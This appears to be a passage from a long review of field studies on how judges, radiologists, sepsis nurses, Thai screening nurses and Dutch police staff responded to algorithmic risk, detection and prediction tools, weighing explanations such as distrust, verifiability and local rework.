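Pruss's study tests these explanations because judges ignored the Pennsylvania tool even though it was advisory and nobody used it to monitor them. The tool estimates the chance of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. It applies to people whom a judge sentences after a trial or an open plea, except in drink-driving cases. The Sentencing Commission first used rearrest as the outcome but changed it after critics argued that arrests partly reflect racial profiling.

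The tool scores defendants from 0 to 18. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age alone and one over 49 gets none, and the type of offence and any juvenile record also count. The box reads "Additional Information" for both low and high risk, so a 55-year-old first offender and a 19-year-old with several convictions may get identical boxes. One judge told Pruss that colleagues who know the box comes from a risk tool might take the words as a sign of danger, which would be unfair to the low-risk defendants whom the Commission hoped to keep out of prison.

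Pruss considers two established explanations for the judges' indifference. The first comes from experimental psychologists, who say people tend to give algorithmic advice less weight than comparable human advice because they lack confidence in algorithms. They call this tendency algorithm aversion. The second comes from Brayne and Christin, who say professionals resist algorithms because they fear deskilling and surveillance, fears Pruss also calls automation anxieties.

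About half the judges worried that a formula would hide the humanity of the person in front of them, and several raised racial bias. But distrust was usually not their main reason for ignoring the tool, and it tended to come up only when Pruss asked about their other concerns. Over half wanted information this tool didn't give them, such as the effect of different sentences on reoffending, and one said "Show me the math". A small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. One judge who had complained of racial bias also called risk assessment science, "so we need to use it".

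The order in which people give their reasons is weak evidence of which matters most, since a judge may start with the complaint that is easiest to make to a stranger. The judges' ignorance of the tool is better evidence for Pruss's view. Nearly all of them misunderstood it in some way, and a judge who did not know that her county had the tool could hardly have been avoiding it out of distrust or fear.

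The evidence on automation anxiety is more mixed. One judge said within ten seconds of the start that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine judges said that judges dislike taking instructions, though none of the nine included themselves, and seven thought their own sentencing was better than their colleagues'. Some, especially in Philadelphia, disliked any mandate that limited their discretion. But Pruss points out that nobody was using the tool to monitor the judges. Nearly all of them also said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which constrain a judge far more than a text box does. In the body of the article, she concludes that these fears are unlikely to explain the resistance entirely. Her abstract makes the stronger claim that distrust and automation anxiety cannot account for it.

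She replaces them with the three organisational causes, which worked together: the weakened tool, the counties' settled habits with reports, and poor communication with judges, one of whom wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the most populous counties, the pre-sentence reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant.

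Following the recommendation could also keep a defendant in jail for the 60 days or longer that a pre-sentence report can take. One judge refused to hold people for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Probation officers had feared more requests for reports than they had staff to handle, and one was thankful that this never happened. A judge who declines to order a report for these reasons is protecting the defendant or the probation office, and may not be concerned about his own discretion.

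The Commission found that the rate of reports had not changed, which Pruss describes as no impact on sentencing. Distrust, fear and indifference would all leave the rate unchanged, so this finding does not help in choosing between them.

### Which explanation fits which site

The discretion account is most convincing for the police, because officers who interfere with the equipment in their cars presumably risk discipline, and people seldom run that risk over a tool that merely bores them. For the lawyers in Brayne and Christin's court, the account depends more on what they said. They could ignore the scores without risk, so they would have behaved the same way if they had found the scores unhelpful, as Pennsylvania's judges did.

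Pruss's organisational account fits Pennsylvania better than its rivals do, but partly because critics had the score removed from the tool. If the Commission had kept the score on display, a sentence that departed from it would have been easier to criticise, and the judge who objected to being a robot might well have fought the tool. Removing the score also removed most of what a judge could have feared, so the absence of fear in Pennsylvania is weak evidence about courts where judges see a score.

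Neither account covers the four pretrial courts well. Their judges knew about the scores and many found them useful, so ignorance of the tool or a belief that it was useless doesn't explain their behavior well. Fear of deskilling is also an unlikely motive for a judge who opens a hearing by announcing that a risk assessment guides her. Concern for legitimacy fits these judges better. It also helps explain the behavior of Virginia's pretrial officers, who worried about blame as much as the judges did but responded differently. Prosecutors held the officers personally responsible for the tool's recommendations, so much that one agency printed a disclaimer on every report. A judge can deflect blame by attributing a decision to the score, but an officer whose agency's name is on the report can be blamed for a recommendation the officer never chose. Professionals who expect to be blamed themselves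 have a reason to alter the score or argue against it, whatever they think of its accuracy.

The Ohio assessment is a partial test of how much a tool's usefulness explains judges' response to it. It avoided most of the faults that Pruss finds in the Commission's tool, but judges told her that even the reports containing it had never "dramatically changed" their minds about a sentence. In Pennsylvania, more people might have read a better tool's results without many sentencing decisions changing.

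## The view that professionals use only what they can check

One of the Pennsylvania judges told Pruss "Show me the math", which suggests another reason for not using a tool. A professional who has to answer for a decision may use a result only when she can check it against evidence she already trusts, however well the tool performs on average. This explanation doesn't depend on why managers bought the tool or how much the professional values her independence.

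Most of the evidence comes from the three radiology departments that Lebovitz and colleagues observed in 2019. None of the three tools showed how it reached its results, and in every department the result usually differed from the radiologist's first judgment. When the two matched, radiologists were relieved and finished the report quickly. One said that a scan with no marks "puts a big smile on my face". When they differed, the radiologist became less certain, and what she did next depended on the department.

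### Lung nodules

Chest radiologists worry a great deal about overlooking a nodule. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections of the body, and the radiologist scrolls through it several times, first in five-millimetre slices and then in one-millimetre slices. When she sees a white spot, she follows it through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continues as a path is probably a blood vessel, and one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. She can also change the contrast to bring out differences between tissues, which radiologists call windowing. Some areas remain hard to see because they lie behind a rib or because the patient did not breathe in deeply. Judging whether a nodule is likely to be cancer is easier, since radiologists have fairly explicit criteria, such as whether it is larger than five millimetres and has grown. One radiologist stopped worrying about a three-millimetre nodule when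 she found it at the same size on a scan from five years earlier.

A radiologist the researchers call Dr T had finished this process when the software marked three places he had not flagged. He examined each on the scan, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues use the term AI interrogation practices for the steps by which experts examine an AI result and relate it to their own judgment. Here the steps were zooming in on the marked area, scrolling back and forth through the tissue around it, adjusting the contrast and comparing earlier scans. Radiologists already used these techniques to search for nodules, so they needed no new skill to check a mark.

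Radiologists sometimes rejected a mark after checking it. Dr F looked at two unexpected marks and quickly identified both as bits of bone that stick out into the chest and can resemble nodules. Lebovitz and colleagues count this as using the tool, because he examined the marks before rejecting them. They report that radiologists who overruled the software in this way felt surer of their final diagnosis.

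Some chest radiologists had come to depend on the software's marks. When a fault stopped the results from loading one afternoon, Dr V messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited. She eventually scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without them. She valued the software because "every now and then it picks up something real", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is usually right.

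None of these radiologists learned why the software had marked a particular spot. Dr T checked the spot for a nodule, which he could do without that explanation. An opaque tool can therefore be usable if the user can verify its output independently.

### Mammograms

Each breast radiologist read the images of more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each case. Each patient had four two-dimensional and four three-dimensional images, on which early cancer can appear as faint white specks in white tissue. One radiologist compared the search to looking for "a snowball in a snowstorm". Deciding whether a finding was cancer was harder than spotting it, because malignant tissue often looks like healthy tissue and the evidence may conflict. Dr C found a small grey oval with sharp edges in a patient whose history suggested no raised risk. The oval had not changed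 for several years. All of this suggested it was harmless, but she called the patient back for more tests, saying "I just can't ignore that spot".

Radiologists could click once to see the software's results on the mammogram, where a star marked a mass, a triangle marked a calcification (a fleck of calcium that is sometimes an early sign of cancer), and a plus sign marked both. Dr C could not see why the software had marked some calcifications and not others that looked the same to her. Radiologists in this department typically glanced at a mark and moved on. Dr L said of the results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it". Some marks fell on things the radiologists had already considered, such as old scars or a mass that had been there for years.

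The radiologists also disregarded the software when it failed to mark something that worried them. Dr I said that a radiologist could not cancel a biopsy just because the software had found nothing. In one case, a colleague of Dr L's called a patient back about an area the software had not marked, and Dr L judged the area benign when she read the new images a week later. Lebovitz and colleagues say that radiologists often recorded benign judgments after such call-backs, so paying more attention to the software might have spared some women a second visit. This is uncertain because the researchers had no long-term record of these patients' health. Dr I's rule is reasonable even if it causes some unnecessary call-backs, since a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra appointment.

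### Bone age

Paediatric radiologists estimate a child's bone age, or skeletal maturity, to help decide on treatments such as growth hormones. They compare an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook of standard images, find the closest match, and work out whether the result is normal for the child's age. The radiologists considered this task straightforward and were keen to have software do it. The software filled in a bone age in the draft report before the radiologist opened the case. But it gave the age in years and months, such as "6 years 4 months", while the radiologists were used to working in whole years.

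Dr D compared the X-ray with the textbook and estimated one boy's bone age at between eight and nine. The software put it between nine and ten, and closer to ten. "Now I'm going to try to find why it said that," she said. She checked the X-ray and the textbook again, saw nothing new and kept her first estimate. On another occasion, she and a colleague, Dr A, tried to work out whether the software was using the wrist bones, which some radiologists rely on less than the fingers, but they could not tell.

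Dr D tried to check the result, but she had only one X-ray and one textbook, and had already used both to reach her own estimate. A chest radiologist, by contrast, could look at a marked spot in thinner slices, at another contrast or on an older scan. Dr D also could not test parts of the number separately, because it summarised the whole hand.

*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier conference paper on part of the same fieldwork, reports that radiologists accepted the software's bone ages mainly when they were close to their own estimates. One radiologist who had decided on 12 years was content with the software's 12 years 2 months. He was also willing to report 14 years 2 months for a child he would have put at 14, because two months hardly mattered when the standard deviation was 28 months. When the gap was larger, radiologists usually went back to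 the textbook and kept their own figure, though one said that she sometimes moved hers closer to the software's. They corrected the software in over 68% of cases, by one month to two and a half years.

So radiologists seldom changed their minds when they accepted the software's figure. But the software did influence how some of them reported their results. One dictated a bone age of 13 years and 4 months because she judged the hand slightly less mature than the 13 years 6 months standard. She explained, "I guess I've been doing that since the AI started doing it." Colleagues objected that nobody could recognise a difference of a few months on an X-ray. If they were right, she had copied the software's precision without better evidence to support it.

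### Why checking took hold in one department

Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' practice engaged augmentation, meaning that experts relate the software's results to their own knowledge and are willing to change their minds. They call the practice in the other two departments unengaged "augmentation" (their quotation marks), because the radiologists there opened the results but mostly ignored them or accepted them without much thought.

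Opacity cannot explain the difference, because all three tools were equally opaque, and attitudes to AI were also similar. The researchers suggest three other possible factors for later research to test: whether the tool could reduce the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time she had, and how much she could see with her other equipment.

Time pressure explains the breast department well, because checking several marks could use up most of the three minutes. It explains bone age less well, since a paediatric radiologist did only seven or eight assessments a day and Dr D took the time to look again. Limited imaging detail is a better explanation for bone age, where radiologists had only a single X-ray. Breast radiologists could compare images from earlier years and sometimes had ultrasound, so they lacked time more than material.

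The kind of uncertainty probably matters as well. Chest radiologists were mostly afraid of overlooking something, and a circle on the scan showed them where to look. Breast radiologists worried most about whether something they had already seen was malignant. When the software put a triangle over a calcification the radiologist had already noticed, it gave her an opinion about malignancy but no evidence. Radiologists had little uncertainty about bone age before the software, which made them less certain.

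Chest radiologists also thought the marks were worth the time, and Dr F said they made up for his own limitations. This perception can't be the whole explanation, because it is partly a result of checking. Radiologists will keep checking marks if they sometimes find a nodule they had missed, and will stop if they find nothing for years. In the 2019 paper, Lebovitz describes breast radiologists whose opinions had become fixed in this way. They said the software marked things that were obvious to them and rarely found anything they had missed.

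This suggests a simpler explanation for the breast department, which is that the tool may not have been much use to experts. Published research reported that it identified malignancies at about the same rate as trained radiologists, but that rate does not show how often it caught cancers they missed. A tool that is as accurate as a radiologist and makes the same mistakes adds nothing to her reading. The breast radiologists could often check the marks, at least roughly, and on this explanation they ignored the tool because they had learned from checking that it was not worth their time.

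A quick dismissal may also rest on a lot of earlier checking. Dr G knew that the software would mark normal scarring and stable calcium, so she could reject each mark without studying it. An observer who saw only that moment would record a perfunctory glance. The chest radiologist Dr F dismissed the bony marks almost as quickly, and the researchers counted that as interrogation. Whether a rejection looks informed or careless depends partly on how much of the reasoning the radiologist says aloud.

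The two accounts of the fieldwork also differ on the chest department. Lebovitz's 2019 account was based on observing 34 radiologists and just over 500 diagnoses, about a third of which involved AI. She wrote that the AI's marks made chest and breast radiologists pause briefly but rarely led to a meaningful change in the diagnosis. The 2022 article, based on about twice as many diagnoses, reports that chest radiologists regularly updated their opinions. Perhaps she saw more revisions in the later months, or the three researchers interpreted the notes differently when they analysed them together. Neither account gives the number of chest diagnoses that changed, so it is hard to judge how much the departments differed.

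The two papers also differ on seniority. The 2019 paper reports that some senior radiologists used the detection tools less consistently and that trainees relied on them more, whereas the later article reports that senior and junior radiologists used them similarly. The samples may explain this difference, since the earlier one included eight residents, who were still in training, and the later one included only licensed doctors and senior fellows.

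Lebovitz and colleagues also argue that unengaged augmentation is closer to automation. That is true of a radiologist who signs the software's bone age without thinking about it, but not of one who ignores a mark on a mammogram, because she makes the diagnosis exactly as she would have without the software. Engagement is not always better, either. The researchers warn that experts who routinely come to agree with the software may also pick up its errors.

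Engagement also takes time. Doctors usually ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in serious doubt, but the software gave one on every case, so radiologists in all three departments spent extra time. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may therefore press its staff to check less, and end up with unengaged use. According to the article, the American government required insurers from 2003 to pay for AI in breast screening, and breast centres then bought it widely. A tool that brings in payments can stay in place even if radiologists ignore it, which would resemble the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

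The study covers only three departments, and several factors vary together across them, so it cannot show which factor matters most. The researchers worked in one well-resourced hospital with leading experts, and they expect less engagement in hospitals with fewer resources. The software dates from 2019 or earlier. The researchers did not follow the patients, whereas later trials of AI in breast screening have.

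### What an accuracy figure is worth to an expert

A leader of AI research at the hospital thought that radiologists did not need explanations "as long as you show users that the tool performs well". *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a companion study by the same three researchers, questions this view, arguing that published accuracy figures may be less informative to an expert than they seem.

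Developers train this kind of software on past cases labelled with an answer, such as "malignant" or "nine years". They call these answers the ground truth and measure the software's accuracy by how often it matches them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of hiring software, which learns from past candidates whom somebody has labelled good or not good. If the labels are only opinions, a high accuracy score shows only that the software agrees with those opinions.

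The developers of one bone-age tool in the study used the average reading of three paediatric radiologists as the ground truth. One of the three had only two years' experience after specialist training. If the three read a hand X-ray as eight, nine and ten years, software that gave nine would be scored as exactly right. A radiologist at another hospital who read it as eight would think the software was a year out, and no further test could show who was right, because there is no independent measure of bone age.

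Between January and November 2019, the researchers followed 23 managers at the hospital, most of them practising radiologists, as they considered five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews. The managers paid particular attention to the AUC, the chance that a tool will give a higher score to a randomly chosen case labelled as diseased than to one labelled as healthy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The bone-age tool's reported AUC was 0.989, measured against radiologists' judgments of what was normal. A mammography tool had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists'.

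The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five tools disappointed them. When they projected the output of a tool for outlining brain tumours, one said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." Looking for reasons, they began to question the labels, including their own. One of their labels for a brain tumour had patchy areas, and they could not agree on how it should have been drawn. Another manager questioned the field's usual standard, the radiologist's own reading: "is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

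Lebovitz and colleagues also found that the people who made the labels had worked differently from radiologists in practice. The developers of one tool had radiologists read mammograms without the patients' earlier images, because they wanted a like-for-like comparison with the software. In ordinary practice, reading a mammogram without the earlier images counts as malpractice. The software learned only from the recorded answers. The researchers describe a gap between these answers, which they call know-what, and know-how, the skills and habits an expert uses to reach an answer she is prepared to defend.

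An expert who knows this has some reason to be unimpressed by a score of 0.989. The score measures how well the software agrees with three colleagues she has never met, and she may disagree with the colleague beside her. One paediatric radiologist said that she would trust the bone-age software more if she knew that experienced specialists had labelled its data. But the average of three readers is usually more reliable than one reader, so perhaps Dr D should have moved some way towards the software's estimate. Laboratory measures such as weight on advice rest on this kind of reasoning.

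The critique also explains less about the managers' decisions than it may seem to. It applies to three of the five tools, whose labels were expert opinions. The developers of the two breast tools used biopsies or follow-up results, which are much stronger evidence. But the managers went ahead with the three tools that had weaker labels and hesitated over the other two.

The managers' reasons had more to do with risks and alternatives. They thought their existing method of measuring brain tumours so poor that, as one put it, "almost anything would be an improvement". They wanted the third tool to sort chest X-rays by urgency, and could tolerate some mistakes because radiologists would still read every image. A mistake about breast cancer would be more serious, and the managers' own trial of the breast ultrasound software had mostly compared it with a single radiologist's opinion. The software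 also made radiologists draw a box around each lesion, which took extra time.

The three-department study supports this. The vendors of its CT and mammography tools had trained them on long-term outcomes, so the critique applies mainly to its bone-age tool. The CT and mammography tools had similar, relatively good labels, yet chest radiologists used theirs and breast radiologists ignored theirs. Good labels may be necessary to persuade an expert who looks into how a tool was made, but they did not persuade the breast radiologists, who judged the software by its marks.

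### What the radiologist knows and the software does not

In *Invisible to Machines* (2024), Anichini, Natali and Cabitza focus on information the software is never given, rather than on how opaque it is. They spent 18 months interviewing radiologists in hospitals and screening centres and observing some of them at work, focusing on two deep-learning tools that detect abnormalities on chest X-rays and mammograms. The fieldwork took place in 2019 and 2020, so it adds other workplaces to the evidence from the American hospital, but not newer software.

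They argue that a radiologist decides whether a visible abnormality is a disease partly from its context, such as the patient's history and other clinical information, and partly from experience that she could not easily put into words. The tools do not process any of this, so she may be right to reject a mark even if the software has read the image correctly. Dr Z in the breast department did something similar when she ignored a mark on a mass that she had seen on images from earlier years.

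Dr Z could check the software's mark, and she rejected it because she had better information. Her case complicates the idea that professionals reject software because they cannot check it. A fuller explanation would not have changed her mind, though it might have shown her sooner that the software had not used the earlier images.

Anichini and colleagues argue that radiologists' ways of working do not always conflict with the software. In their view, radiologists can come to trust a tool in some settings, but this takes work, because somebody has to decide each time whether the result is accurate. They call this work invisible because the usual comparisons of human and machine accuracy leave it out. They cite earlier research on older detection software, which found that radiologists had to learn the software's strengths and weaknesses and that this knowledge became part of their skill. If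 so, a department that replaces its software loses some of its radiologists' ability to judge the results.

### Whether explanations would help

If radiologists ignored results because they could not see the reasons for them, software that gave reasons should be easier to use. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, make a philosophical case for this. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the software recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind and knows more when she sees her next patient. If the software had been opaque, she could have deferred to it and reached the same decision, but she would not have learned about the risk. An explanation could also help her spot a mistake, such as the software connecting ethnicity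 with the wrong condition.

Lim and colleagues' argument depends on the explanation being accurate. Some software is simple enough for people to follow directly. For more complex software, developers can build a second model that approximates how the software reaches its results. Lim and colleagues count this as transparent only if the approximation is very close, and they accept that such accuracy may be impossible for the most useful software. A fluent written explanation that did not reflect how the software reached its result would fail their test, and it might even make matters worse because a doctor could find it convincing.

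The chest radiologists' experience is a problem for part of this argument. Lim and colleagues draw on Kempt and Nagel, who hold that a disagreement with unexplained software can only be decided in favour of one side, not really resolved. But Dr T resolved his disagreement by looking at the scan, and reached a diagnosis that neither he nor the software had given at first. He did not need an explanation from the software because he could find reasons for a diagnosis himself. Explanations should matter more where the user has no other evidence to turn to, as with bone age.

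The hospital could have tested this. Developers could already produce maps showing which parts of an X-ray had most affected the bone-age software's result, but the hospital did not install them. Such a map could have answered Dr D's question about the wrist bones. She would have had a reason to discount the result if the map had highlighted them, and a reason to look again if it had highlighted the fingers. It would not have shown her what a hand of 11 years 8 months looks like. In the breast department, a map might have helped even less, because the software already marked where it had found something and the radiologists wanted to know why it mattered.

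Neither the hospital fieldwork nor the philosophical argument shows whether visual or verbal explanations make results easier to check in a working department. Lebovitz and colleagues expect them to help, but point out that explanations take time to read and that professionals who can check a result may not be willing to. They suggest that requiring professionals to explain why they overruled the software might encourage them to examine it. In a breast department where each radiologist sees over 100 patients a day, such a rule could also make it quicker to accept a mark than to overrule it.

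## The view that tools work only after local rework

The explanations so far concern what a single professional does with a tool's result, such as citing it, checking it or leaving it unread. Some fieldworkers instead study what happens between colleagues when a tool arrives. They report that professionals often neither accept nor reject the tool, and that it becomes usable only after someone has reorganized the work around it.

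In *Repairing Innovation*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins make this argument about a sepsis-detection system at Duke University Hospital. In their view, a new system breaks social arrangements that used to work, such as who phones whom and who may question whose judgment. They call mending these arrangements repair work. *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, a 2020 Data & Society article, describes repair as "creating a new set of practices and possibilities", so the term covers more than restoring the old arrangements.

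### From a score to a phone call

Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. About one in five patients admitted to the Duke hospital develop it, and about one in ten of those die during their stay. Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis, but the treatment is fairly standard. Staff take blood cultures, measure blood lactate and give antibiotics within three hours, and complete further steps within six. Duke's clinicians thought that most failures came from missed follow-up and that detection was the smaller problem.

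Before Sepsis Watch, the hospital had tried automatic warnings that popped up in the electronic record, more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of these notifications. The Sepsis Watch team therefore put a nurse between the software and the physician.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a sepsis alert works. Every hour, the software uses vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and medical history to estimate the chance that each adult in the emergency department will meet the sepsis criteria within the next four hours. A patient whose estimated chance is above 60% appears on a tablet as a red card. A separate check every five minutes turns the card black if the patient already meets the criteria.

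A rapid response nurse, who has a critical care background and answers urgent calls throughout the hospital, carries the tablet. She phones the emergency physician in charge about every red or black card. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment, she moves the card to a treatment list and tracks the tests and drugs until staff have completed them. Otherwise she moves it to a list of screened patients. She is not allowed to diagnose sepsis herself, and she must speak to the physician before moving any card.

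The 60% is a point on the software's own scale. At that setting, only about 20% of the patients it marked as high-risk had sepsis. Sendak (2020) reports in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and seven were at high risk. A nurse who followed the instructions would therefore have made about 21 calls a day, five or six of them about patients who would not develop sepsis.

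### What the nurses added

The plan assumed that a nurse could look at a card and phone the physician, but the nurses first opened the patient's record and read the complaint, the history, the laboratory values and the notes by emergency staff. Sendak and colleagues say that the designers had not specified this chart review. The nurses started it because physicians asked questions that the card could not answer, and one interviewee called it "due diligence". *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) includes the chart review in the official procedure.

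Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019, a few months after the launch. One nurse said she always mentioned something from the record "to show that this is not like, a cold call". Nurses grouped patients by area of the department so one call could cover several, and they avoided ringing just before a shift change. They opened with "how are you" or asked whether it was a good time. According to Data & Society, they asked how physicians were partly to judge their mood. Elish and Watkins count this as emotional labour, which means managing feelings as part of a job.

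Other changes went through a committee. The nurses had at first phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. They began phoning the bedside nurse directly, because that nurse would give the antibiotics. They also used a paper form alongside the tablet. In the second version of the app, the developers allowed longer comments and let nurses add them to any patient, but they did not aim to get rid of the paper form.

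Some of the rework caused delays. Nurses felt uncomfortable calling a senior physician about a patient with almost nothing in the record yet, so they often waited for more information. At Duke, the median time from arrival in the emergency department to meeting the sepsis criteria was just under two hours. A nurse who waited an hour for laboratory results would have used up about half of the warning time the software could give in a typical case.

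### Physicians who did not want the call

Emergency physicians were less enthusiastic. One told Sandhu, "Every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow." Another had noticed that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after he or she ordered blood cultures. The order probably helped trigger the call, because the developers had included clinicians' own actions, such as ordering tests and drugs, among the software's inputs to make its predictions more accurate. A physician who ordered a culture because she suspected an infection could therefore raise the patient's score and then get a call about that same suspicion.

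Some physicians feared at first that a recorded warning would expose them to a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat. Others asked why the software had put a patient at high risk. Nobody could explain that, so the nurse could only describe what was in the chart. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output need not be explainable but a clinical decision must be justified, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work. At Duke, the nurses did much of that work.

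The nurses dealt with resistance mostly by giving way. One told Sandhu that if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them", since the physician had seen the patient and she had not. This deference probably made the calls tolerable, but it also meant that nobody defended the score when a physician disagreed with it. The developers were also careful to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" in all their communications, and after the interviews they stopped requiring a call when the physician had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

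Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, writes that the arrangement reversed the usual hierarchy, with nurses prompting physicians about a diagnosis. She also reports that emergency physicians, unlike the hospital's managers, did not see sepsis as a priority for their department. Physicians in Sandhu's study gave a different reason for their lack of enthusiasm, saying that they thought about sepsis constantly and that the system would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with a poor record of treating it.

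Yet the physicians preferred a phone call to a pop-up, which they were more likely to ignore. One said that imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down made them more alert. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement in care came from the nurses' reminders rather than the software's alerts. Duke's trial could not separate these effects, because it compared patients before and after the launch, and the software, the calls and the training all began together. A nurse with a much simpler list of patients might have achieved as much.

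### Who does the work and who records it

Sendak estimates that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time. The estimate excludes the hours of the many graduate students, medical students and clinical fellows who worked on it, and it doesn't separate out nursing time. The hospital also created a full-time post to liaise between the departments involved.

The nurses did their share during ordinary 12-hour shifts, alongside their duties elsewhere in the hospital. The hospital paid for those hours, but the fieldwork describes no extra pay for the new skill, and Royer raises proper compensation as an open question. The weekly reports counted new patients on the tablet, how long each one waited on the first list and how many received each treatment on time, but not calls or chart reviews. If a nurse spent ten minutes reading a record before calling, the reports would have shown only a longer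 wait.

Elish and Watkins argue that institutions undervalue such work because they associate innovation with building a system, which they describe as typically elite and masculine. The nurses themselves often enjoyed the role. One preferred it to "putting out fires on the unit", and another welcomed "a totally new job title". These nurses may have been more contented than others, since hospital leaders issued the invitations and four of the 15 people Sandhu interviewed had helped develop the system.

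UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, made the kind of checking that Duke's nurses had to invent a formal job. Its intensive care nurses work in a centre with six monitors in front of them, each watching as many as 500 patients (Colorado Sun, 2023). When an alert arrives, the nurse checks the chart, can look into the room by camera and then decides whether to contact the staff at the bedside. These nurses also have more power than Duke's, since they can decide that an alert needs no action, whereas Duke's instructions at first required a call about every red or black card.

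Most of the detailed evidence on Duke comes from the developers of Sepsis Watch, several of whom are named as inventors of a model that the university has licensed to a company. Elish had independent funding but co-wrote one of the developers' papers. The developers' account of the nurses' unplanned work is fairly credible, because it shows that their own plan was incomplete, but they have more reason to be generous about how well the project turned out.

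The general claim is harder to test than the Duke case suggests. In *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala describe breakdown and repair as a constant feature of digital products, which companies release half-finished and fix as they go. If so, researchers will find repair work around both successful and failed tools, and its presence at one successful site does not show that it caused the success. Comparing sites that use the same tool but do different amounts of rework would be a better test. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to its two community hospitals in June 2019, which could have allowed such a comparison.

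### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Nurses in Thailand had much less room to rework their tool. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has only about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes. Under the older system they also assessed the pictures themselves, with varying skill, before sending them to an ophthalmologist. Google had developed software that could grade a photograph within minutes and indicate whether the patient needed a referral.

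For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that were using the system. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the health ministry, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers wanted to know which conditions in the clinics affected the software's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

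One problem was the quality of the photographs. The software would not grade a picture below a set standard. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020) reports that the software rejected more than 20% of patients' images because of problems such as variable lighting, though it had been about 90% accurate at detecting disease. Sometimes a nurse could see from a blurred picture that the eye was healthy, but she still had to retake it or accept a referral she thought pointless.

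The clinic had to upload each image for grading, so the queue grew when the connection was slow. Patients who had come early in the morning waited longer, even though the main attraction was getting a result immediately.

A referral could also mean a long journey to a hospital and a day away from work. Some nurses expected the trip to be a hardship and often unnecessary, so they discouraged patients from joining the study that accompanied the software. Unlike the nurses at Duke, who changed how they delivered a result, these nurses influenced which patients the software assessed at all. A log of its results would not include the people they had talked out of taking part.

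These nurses could retake a photograph or advise a patient, but they couldn't lower the software's standard for images or improve the connection. Duke's nurses had a governance committee that met monthly, and the developers released a new version about two months after launch. This may explain more about the two outcomes than any difference in the nurses' willingness to adapt.

Accurate software can still have these problems. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. A retina specialist also read every image as a safety measure, so the study did not remove the specialists' work. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients because of diseased eyes, poor vision or photographs that nobody could grade,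 and those with unusable photographs faced the same journey as those with disease.

### Police officers who replaced the predictions

A group of Dutch police staff went further than Duke's nurses, who passed on every alert, and Thailand's nurses, who influenced which patients the software assessed. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva spent 31 months observing how the Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crime (*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, 2022). The force asked intelligence officers to explain the predictions to police managers. The researchers call these officers knowledge brokers, people who carry knowledge between groups that do not understand each other's work, here the machine learning specialists and the police.

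The officers could not explain the predictions because they could not see how the algorithm worked either. Over time they moved through three roles, which the researchers call messenger, interpreter and curator. They began by passing on the software's predictions, then added their own interpretation, and eventually selected what managers would see and replaced the predictions with their own judgments.

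An invented example shows how each role can lead to the next. The software marks a few streets as likely burglary targets for Thursday evening, and an officer forwards the map. A manager asks why those streets. The officer searches police records, finds two recent break-ins nearby and offers them as the reason, although they may not have affected the calculation. The next week the officer can't find an explanation for one marked area, so he leaves it out to avoid looking foolish. Within a few months he is choosing areas he can explain, including some the software never marked.

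An earlier paper on the same force, Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman's *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, reports that police officers increasingly believed algorithmic decisions were superior and objective, even though the intelligence officers' recommendations were largely subjective. The organisation had created the intelligence officers' job to explain the software, and their opinions ended up carrying the software's authority.

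Filtering a tool's results does not always amount to substitution. The chest radiologists also rejected some of their software's marks, but their AI interrogation practices included checking the scan first. The Dutch officers had no comparable way to check a prediction. They could search the records, but these describe past crimes. Even an evening without a burglary does not show that a prediction was wrong, since a patrol may have kept the burglar away.

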